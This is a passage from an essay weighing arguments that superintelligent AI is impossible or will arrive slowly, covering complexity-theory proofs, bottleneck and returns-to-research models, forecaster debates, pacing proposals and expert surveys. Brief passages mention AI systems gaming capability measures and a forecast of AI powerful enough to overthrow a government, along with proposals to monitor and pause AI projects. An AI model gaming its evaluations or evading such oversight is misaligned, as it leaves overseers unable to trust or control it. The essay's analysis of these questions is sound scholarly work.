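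Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of bits needed to describe the situation. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The last term is a margin that may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If four of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 4% of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*, Ingenia needs an algorithm that succeeds 5% of the time, and her method only has to produce one on a small share of attempts.

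The theorem is that the problem is intractable even with this seemingly very low bar. In computer science, a problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. Going from 10 bits to 100 raises the number of steps from 100 to 10,000 if the time grows as *n*², but from about a thousand to about 10³⁰ if it grows as 2ⁿ. The proof shows that Ingenia's problem is "NP-hard", which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems. Computer scientists very widely believe that those problems have no fast methods, but nobody has proved it.

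The proof relies on an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. We get a stream of examples, each a string of bits with a single bit as its label, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some small, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that size predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that working out which is true is intractable. van Rooij and colleagues then reason by contradiction:

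1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method, M.
2. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test whatever algorithm M produces on fresh examples. Repeat several times and keep the best.
4. If the best one clearly beats chance, answer "perfect"; otherwise, answer "chance".

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. So M doesn't exist.

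Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that systems which seem human-like are "decoys" that careful testing will expose. They also argue that building the mind piece by piece won't help, because if engineers could quickly build each piece and quickly join them, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

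### The objection about data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the second step of the proof. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance aren't human behaviour. A method that works on human behaviour might fail completely on those examples, so no contradiction follows.

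Requiring M to work on any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly would close the gap, and the appendix to the theorem does require M to learn "regardless of the distribution". The proof then works, but it shows that no fast method can learn from examples every pattern that looks learnable. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s, and it is no longer a claim about human-like AI.

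Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. With the same substitution, the proof would also apply to an even easier task, telling dark images from bright ones.

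The mistake is like calling a particular sudoku impossible because sudoku in general is hard. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, people mostly make legal moves when they play chess and use grammatical sentences when they write. A learning method can have built-in tendencies, or inductive biases, that suit such structure, just as the networks that learned ImageNet had a design that suits natural images. Nobody has proved whether a suitable design exists for human behaviour as a whole.

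Repairing the proof would first require a mathematical definition of human behaviour precise enough to reason about, which would be hard to produce. Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that no fast method can learn. For example, people can follow algorithms that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. But people usually need pen and paper for this, and if the data include the written steps, learning may become easy. If the data leave them out, the problem may be hard for reasons unrelated to thinking, just as no learner could predict a message encrypted with a secret random key.

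Iris van Rooij has stressed publicly that the theorem's distributions are not completely arbitrary, because it covers only those that a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this is still far too broad, since it includes the output of cryptographic functions. His critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest (2026) repeated in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems built in the short term are decoys. Guerzhoy seems clearly right about the gap. He doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is feasible, and the failure of one impossibility proof doesn't show that.

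Even if someone closed the gap, another problem would remain. Intractability concerns how the computation required grows as *n* grows without limit. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that results of this kind are mainly about fully general solutions in the limit and have little bearing on the practical bounds on AI or on people. A problem can be intractable in general and still be manageable at the sizes we care about. The theorem doesn't give a number of years, so the claim about "the next few decades" needs other evidence.

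The available evidence fits poorly with van Rooij and colleagues' claim that real systems fail even Ingenia's low standard. They cite tests in which AI makes errors that people don't, but the standard is to do slightly better than chance, and a system can make such errors while doing far better than that. A chatbot's reply to a question is very often something a person would write, while a random string of letters almost never is.

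Complexity theory can also help explain why machine learning works. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) notes that training data often come from processes more complex than anything a model could compute exactly. Models use probability for what they can't compute, so they don't have to reproduce the process itself.

### Complex systems

The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument that AI equal to or beyond human intelligence is impossible "for mathematical reasons". University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* gives two reasons: human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and nobody can model such systems mathematically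 in a way that lets them run in a computer.

Reviewers have taken the book seriously. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, called it "formidable" in the philosophy journal *dialectica*. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* looked for the best book that argued against imminent, world-ending AI and engaged with the technical issues, and chose this one.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is plausible if a "model" has to predict exactly what the system will do. No forecaster can tell us whether it will rain in Buffalo on a given afternoon next year, because tiny differences in the starting conditions grow into large ones. Presumably no computer could predict what a particular person will say that far ahead either. But a weather simulation can still produce realistic storms without predicting the actual ones, and a program could likewise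 hold a sensible conversation without predicting what any particular person would say. Human brains are intelligent even though none of them is an accurate model of another.

A defender can argue that complex systems don't keep to fixed patterns, so past examples may be a poor guide to the future. Language shifts, and every long conversation ends up unlike any before it. This is a real difficulty for a system that learns from old data, and it may explain some of the mistakes AI makes in unfamiliar situations. But people also have only past experience to learn from. To prove that no computer could overcome the difficulty, a defender would have to show that brains deal with novelty in a way no program could, and the complexity of brains doesn't show this.

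The argument also needs a third premise, that only a working model of the brain could be as intelligent as a brain. Today's AI systems are not models of the brain in the required sense. Developers choose a general design and then adjust billions of numbers until the system performs better, which doesn't require equations that describe how a person thinks.

It's also unclear whether the barrier is one of principle. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming it would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." This forecast about mathematics could well be right, but it makes "never" depend on a discovery not happening, and someone who expects AI to speed up mathematics has a reason to be less sure of the forecast.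 The same press release answers Elon Musk's 2020 prediction, that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years, with "not by 2025, not ever!" The failure of Musk's prediction would support only "not by 2025."

### Whether the arguments also rule out brains

An argument "proves too much" if the same reasoning would rule out something we know exists. Human brains and the process that produced them both exist, so they make good test cases.

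If the brain is a physical system whose behaviour a computer could calculate, then every mathematician is already a machine in Lucas's sense, and his argument would show that mathematicians can't do the mathematics they already do. Lucas accepts that minds are not machines, which is the conclusion of his argument. Penrose wants to keep the mind physical, so he needs physics that no computer can reproduce. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that quantum processes in the brain supply it. This avoids the problem, but it relies on a new physical theory that needs evidence of its own.

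It also makes Penrose the clearest example of someone who can hold that superintelligence is possible, but not by AI. If brains use non-computable physics, a larger or better brain might be superintelligent even if no computer could be. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that thought may be a broader kind of computation than a standard computer can perform. But if engineers could use the same physics, as Chalmers suggests, Penrose's "never" would apply only to computers as we know them, and whether the new devices counted as AI would be debatable.

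Van Rooij and colleagues write that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", yet evolution created such systems. Guerzhoy argues that anyone who believes this must either deny the standard belief that problems of this kind have no fast solution, or accept that human language arose through an event so unlikely that we should never have expected it, and that we notice it only because we are here. He finds the first easier to believe.

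There is a third option, because the theorem is about a narrower problem than the one evolution solved. Ingenia has to imitate human behaviour from examples, whereas evolution had no examples to match and only had to produce creatures that survived and reproduced. So the existence of humans doesn't refute the theorem, but it does count against the broader claim that no feasible procedure can create human-like minds. If the number of steps needed to create a mind doubled with each extra bit in the description of a situation, 200 bits (about 25 letters of text) would take some 10⁶⁰ steps. Shulman and Bostrom's highest estimate for simulating the whole evolution of nervous systems is less than 10⁵² operations, so either evolution was extremely lucky or the real problem has structure that makes it much easier than the worst case.

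Children are a closer comparison, since they do learn from examples of human behaviour, and they need far fewer than an AI system does. Evolution has already prepared a child's brain for this learning, but raising this as an objection concedes Guerzhoy's point that learning is feasible for a system with the right inductive biases.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument doesn't rule out brains, because a brain doesn't have to run on a computer. But evolution is still a difficulty for them, because it produced a complex system with human intelligence by trial and error, without a mathematical model of anything. If they reply that trial and error can't succeed when the result must run on a computer, they are relying on a limit of computers that they have yet to establish, and no longer on the complexity of brains.

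### Superhuman performance or an exact copy

A machine could be superintelligent without being much like a person. Suppose Penrose is right that people can recognise the truth of certain sentences that a computer never could. These sentences would be extraordinarily long for any formal system rich enough to describe a mind, and nobody has ever needed one outside this debate. A machine that recognised none of them could still outperform us in medicine, engineering, persuasion and nearly all of mathematics, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for a few such exceptions. Penrose also thinks that non-computable processes lie behind human understanding in general, which would matter much more if true, but Gödel's theorem doesn't support that further claim.

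A machine could fail Ingenia's task by being too good, because her algorithm scores only when it does something a human might do. The best chess programs have beaten every human player for many years, partly by choosing moves that no human would consider. If we scored them on resemblance to human play, they would lose marks for their best moves. Developers can also train systems on whether an answer is correct instead of whether it looks human, as when a computer checks a proof or runs a piece of code. The theorem doesn't cover that kind of training. If somebody did prove that human behaviour is unlearnable, a superintelligence might be poor at predicting or imitating people, which would be a substantial weakness but wouldn't stop it from designing a better chip.

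van Rooij and colleagues do say that their result extends to particular abilities such as reasoning, language and problem-solving, since each of these has to work across an unlimited range of situations. Here too, though, they count success as matching what humans do. A system that solves a problem by a route no human would take has solved it.

Landgrebe and Smith claim that machines can't exceed human intelligence, but their premises are about modelling brains. To support that conclusion from those premises, they would have to identify tasks that only a system that works like a brain can do, and enough of them to keep AI well short of "virtually every cognitive task". Finding security holes in software can't be one of those tasks, since machines already do it.

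## Arguments that AI will get there only slowly

Good's intelligence explosion depends on AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. Most arguments for slow progress are reasons to think this speed-up will be small or won't last. They concern practical barriers, so a person can accept all of them and still expect superintelligent AI in the end.

### Bottlenecks

Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the work in a research project and does it *k* times faster, while the rest goes at its old pace. The whole project then speeds up by this factor:

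speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up, and the same calculation applies to a project that AI speeds up. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of its original time, so it is about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make the project only ten times faster, because the other 10% of the work would take as long as before. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) uses this tenfold limit to argue that a single bottleneck is enough to slow self-improvement.

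If AI can do 99% of the work at the same hundredfold speed, the project becomes about 50 times faster. So once AI is fast, the share of AI research it can do matters much more than its speed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. By the formula, even if AI did that 26% instantly, research would become only 1.35 times faster. The true speedup is probably higher, since AI also helps people with the rest of the work.

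Some steps may stay slow no matter who does them. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, and Genewein and colleagues add that there is a limit to how much anyone can speed up the manufacture of better chips. But the formula only holds while the tasks stay the same, and people can reorganise research around a slow step. Developers can, for instance, keep improving one model after its main training run instead of starting a new run each time. It is unclear how much time such workarounds can save.

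A ninefold speed-up cuts 30 years of research to a little over three. A bottleneck supports a timeline of decades only if AI's share of the work stays small for a long time, or if the remaining work is enormous.

Compute, the chips and computer time used in research, might be a bottleneck of that kind, because AI researchers would need it to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. They can in the paper's first model, but not in its second, which accounts for the size of state-of-the-art AI models.

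If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, Chan and colleagues write, AI can't cause an intelligence explosion through better software alone. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve the problem, because they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some things about large models from very small ones, and might get better at it.

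### Returns to research effort

Research also tends to get harder as it goes on. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars companies spent on research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. From 1971 to 2014, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research became 18 times less productive, so they had to spend far more on it. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, treats such evidence as a serious problem for forecasts of explosive growth.

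AI differs from drugs in one important way, which is that a better AI system can join the research staff. Progress speeds up if this workforce grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of the research, and fades if it doesn't. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *E*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research effort. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so Chan and colleagues assume that *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves, and if λ is smaller, it slows down.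 Economists call λ/β the returns to research effort, or *r*, so the dividing line is *r* = 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from historical data on three areas of AI research, and Chan and colleagues report that their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. If software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, which is roughly its recent rate, each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, progress is more than ten times faster, so what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

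The first row of this table follows that calculation. The other two lower λ and keep everything else the same.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 76% as long | about 17 months |
| 1.0 | equally long | about 3.4 years |
| 0.7 | 123% as long | about 9 years |

Even in the last row, where self-improvement fades, software becomes about 500 times more efficient in nine years. Progress keeps slowing after that, but in this model *A* still grows without limit.

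The estimates of *r* are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three areas run from about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values both above and below 1. Companies were also adding compute rapidly throughout the period, and some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to research may have come from that, which would make *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make *r* too low. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area, which could bias the result either way.

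Economists have mostly tested equations like this one on growth of a few percent a year. With *r* above 1, the equation gives infinite progress in a finite time, which can't happen. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because AI will run into physical and computational limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

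These estimates of *r* apply once AI does all AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether AI progress would still accelerate if companies stopped adding researchers and chips today.

Their test multiplies three numbers, and the answer is yes if the product is above 1. One is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, which they put at about 1 because both have been growing roughly threefold a year. Another is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, which is about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The third is how much research effort gains from more capable AI. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

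Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents came into use. This gives a product of about 0.6, so the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. They call the calculation very rough because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and they see evidence that the gain is rising. A company can also speed up without feedback that strong if it keeps adding chips. The result is therefore compatible with METR's assessment, cited by Williams, that Anthropic's models have recently been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate.

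Passing the test for a while wouldn't guarantee a lasting acceleration either. Suppose that training a model involves two steps, each of which uses half the compute, and AI is only good at improving one of them. If it cuts the compute for that step by a factor of 100, the total falls by slightly less than half. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", which end when AI runs out of things it is good at improving.

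*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines bottlenecks and diminishing returns in a single model. As software improves, a company can run more AI researchers, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The paper shows that the weaker of these two effects limits progress, so millions of AI researchers would achieve little if people still had to do almost the same share of the tasks.

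AI might also get very good at AI research without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which help in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities might improve explosively while broad ones lag behind, especially where AI lacks good data, and the resulting system would be very good at designing algorithms without being superintelligent.

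The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, discusses this objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He argues that AI research has good measures of general progress, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods that researchers invent for one task also tend to work on others. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation.

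Patel's critic Cindy Wu replies that he skips over most of the work, which is defining a measure that AI can't game. She has a point, because a system that learns to score well on a test may learn little else. Chan and colleagues add that mathematics and coding give AI fast, reliable feedback, while biology and many other fields may depend on slower, more expensive experiments in the real world. This is another reason to expect AI's abilities to develop unevenly, though the slower ones could lag by two years or 20.

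### Thorstad's objections to the singularity

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, opposes what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the view that self-improving AI systems will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In one of Bostrom's models of such growth, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18.

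He gives five reasons for doubt. Two are the bottlenecks and diminishing returns described above. He also argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, that physical constraints will slow growth, and that large increases in computing power bring only modest increases in intelligence.

He supports these with an example of growth that stopped accelerating. A famous 1960 model, fitted to the growth of the world's population up to then, implied that the population would become infinite in 2026 if the pattern continued. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. So even if AI progress is accelerating now, one cannot assume that it will keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude.

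To support his claim that small differences between designers matter so much, Chalmers compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also suspects that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. If so, more intelligence doesn't reliably improve design ability proportionately. This is a good objection to Chalmers's evidence, but it leaves open what will happen when companies deliberately train AI to do AI research.

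The argument about diminishing returns has weakened somewhat. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if enough additional work goes into finding them. Chan and colleagues' equation already includes diminishing returns, and the outcome still depends on *r*. Thorstad acknowledges that some of his opponents' models include them too, but thinks that even a small decline in productivity adds up over many rounds of self-improvement. He would be right if *r* fell below 1 early on, but current estimates don't show that it will.

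Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These constraints limit how small transistors can get. But companies can also buy more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. That growth can't continue forever, because it takes ever more money and electricity, but it may well continue long enough to matter.

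Thorstad's last argument is that the computing power used in areas such as chess, weather prediction and protein folding has grown exponentially, while performance has improved at best linearly. This depends heavily on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, each additional 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in the rating is exponential growth in the odds. He invited his opponents to suggest a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is one, at least for software tasks, though it doesn't measure intelligence in general.

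In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author reply to Thorstad and other critics. They separate a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version has much better support, avoids many of the objections and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. The distinction also matters for timelines. If self-improvement made AI ten times better at research and then stalled, Thorstad would be right about the singularity, but superintelligence could still arrive decades earlier than it otherwise would.

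Thorstad says his objections don't show that the singularity is physically impossible. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that AI might come close to human intelligence. His case is therefore against one very fast route to superintelligence, and citing it to show that AI will never get there goes beyond what he argued.

### Three slower forecasts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an influential case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt them, each of which takes time. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Narayanan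 and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

They also doubt that AI will leave people far behind at every task. Nobody can forecast elections very accurately, for example, because so much depends on chance, so they don't expect AI to do much better than trained human forecasters. This is a sensible point about some tasks, but an AI could still be superintelligent with a few such exceptions.

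The argument about adoption is convincing as a forecast about the economy but weaker as a forecast of when somebody will build superintelligence. A company could build it long before most hospitals used it. Adoption matters most for self-improvement inside AI companies, where it has been quick. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Slow adoption would delay superintelligence if AI needed years of experience in hospitals, courts and factories to master the work done there, or if disappointing sales left AI companies without the money for more chips.

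Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts more weight on the limits of self-improvement. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he debates Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author. They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data, but learns to use them so much better that about ten years of progress happens in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

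Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot, quickly removing many of AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do. Erdil claims that the evidence is too weak for high confidence, not that he has shown this won't happen. His median date for full automation is 2040. He predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

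Erdil's dates used to be much later. In April 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu recorded a podcast with Patel whose opening segment was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", which would mean the mid-2050s. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* explains that Erdil expected a long wait because acting as a capable agent might be much harder than doing well at specialised tasks. "AGI" and "full automation" may not be exactly the same milestone, but he seems to have made his date about 15 years earlier in under two years. A sceptic who gives a software-only singularity a 10–20% chance within three years has also conceded a lot to the other side.

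Other forecasters have also doubted that automating research would be enough. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely AI progress was to become three times faster before 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When asked to assume that AI could outdo human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the two groups still gave medians of only 20.5% and 18%. With 18 participants, this is weak evidence, and AI has improved a lot since.

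Williams counts himself among the "responsible" sceptics and divides the view they doubt into three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. He doesn't dispute the direction of any of these changes, but he expects self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation to be more gradual.

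One of his reasons is that crazy things rarely happen, so we should start out doubting a forecast of the largest and fastest change in history. But he doesn't think any of the sceptical arguments is decisive. He concludes that sceptics must accept that the other side might be right, and that societies should give this possibility a lot of weight when they decide what to do.

### Slowing down on purpose

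AI could also arrive late because people decide to hold it back. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories warned that AI research might soon accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace, which would give governments and companies the option to slow down without committing them to it.

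On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made the more specific suggestion that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before they passed each limit. Altman and Brockman proposed measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but objected that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

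Any agreement would need a way to detect violations. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare tools to verify compliance, oversee data centres that run automated AI research, and develop ways to pause particular projects there. They also warn that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favours.

None of this is evidence that the technology itself is slow, and many of those who want to slow AI development expect rapid progress otherwise. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If they did, he could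 push his forecast back by years without changing his mind about what AI can do.

### What would make it take decades

Most of the arguments in this debate are about whether progress will accelerate. If it doesn't, it may continue at today's pace, which is already fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that developers have increased training compute four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year. A sceptic who concludes from a lack of acceleration that superintelligence is decades away must also argue either that it would take that long at today's pace or that the pace will fall.

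AI progress could slow if companies ran short of electricity or money for more chips. Progress in algorithms might then slow too, since it has historically depended on growing compute. If *r* were also below 1, AIs doing the research wouldn't make up the difference for long. Someone who expects all this, and thinks important abilities will need slow feedback from the real world, has a reasonable case that superintelligence is decades away. But that case depends on how much progress is still needed. If superintelligence is three years away at today's pace, it would still arrive in 12 years at a quarter of that pace.

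The case that AI will never get there is much weaker. Amdahl's law limits how much research can speed up, but doesn't stop it. When *r* is below 1, improvements keep coming, though each takes longer than the last. Physical limits would stop AI for good only if they lay below superintelligence, and we can't infer that from the width of a transistor. Even if some AI research always required humans, people could keep doing that part. A sceptic would need a sound impossibility argument showing that AI could never learn enough tasks to reach superintelligence.

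Of these barriers, only a ban could last forever even if the technology itself had no limit. It would have to hold in every country that could build superintelligence, now or later. The proposals of late 2026 don't attempt a permanent ban, since companies could pass each limit once they had shown that their safeguards were good enough.

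## What surveys of experts ask and find

None of the arguments for slow progress gives a date, because nobody can measure how much progress is still needed. Several organisations have asked AI researchers for their best guesses, but nearly all the questions are about human-level milestones such as HLMI, FAOL and AGI. The answers bear on superintelligence only indirectly, since anyone who expects HLMI in 2100 presumably doesn't expect superintelligence before then.

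### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of these surveys. In 2016 it contacted researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 answered. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. In 2022, 738 researchers answered, and the date was 2060. Almost all the questions were the same in both years, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Another team ran a follow-up in 2019 but reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so much of its data is hard to compare.

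Researchers' timelines shortened considerably in October 2023, when Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers from six venues. Respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116, 48 years earlier. They gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys probably explains much of the change. The wider sample doesn't seem to explain it, since respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to everyone else.

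Researchers' predicted dates haven't always moved in that direction. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) describes an older poll in which the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. Those dates are earlier than the ones AI Impacts found in either 2016 or 2022. The two projects asked different people, so the later dates don't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind, but it would be a mistake to treat all these surveys as a steady trend.

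AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. That is later than the combined estimate for a similar task in 2023, which was 27 years, or about 2050. Todd also notes that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the flow of fluids.

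Only one of the questions AI Impacts repeats across its surveys comes close to covering superintelligence. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and estimate how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans some years later. The median answer in 2023 was 10% for two years later and 60% for 30 years later, which implies a 40% chance that AI would still not be vastly better than humans three decades after HLMI. This is probably the best support for "slowly" in any of the surveys, though only about 280 people answered the question.

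Respondents also considered a version of Good's argument, in which AI takes over nearly all research, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent put the chance that this is broadly correct at between 41% and 60%. These answers hardly changed from 2016 to 2023, even though the expected date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier.

### From many answers to one date

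AI Impacts asked half of its respondents in how many years the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers. The published date of 2047 is when the average of all the curves reaches 50%.

The average may not match what most respondents think. Suppose three people's curves give 90%, 20% and 10% for arrival by 2040. The average is 40%, although two of the three think that quite unlikely. Or suppose one person is sure FAOL will arrive by 2030 and another is sure it won't arrive before 2100. Their average stays at exactly 50% for the 70 years in between, so if the first person became slightly less sure, the combined date would jump from 2030 to 2100.

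Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that real opinions about FAOL are polarised in much the same way. Even for 2080 or 2100, one large group of respondents has probability curves near zero and another has curves near 100%. A fairly small change in opinion could have produced the shift from 2164 to 2116, so the shift doesn't mean that a typical researcher now expects FAOL 48 years sooner.

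Adamczewski found that the combined result hardly changed when he replaced gamma curves with more flexible ones that match every answer exactly. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. For example, one respondent gave FAOL or a similar milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which reduced the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in 5,000.

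### Whether anyone answered "never"

Gamma curves cannot represent "never", but respondents could type any answer when asked for a number of years. Some wrote "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years.

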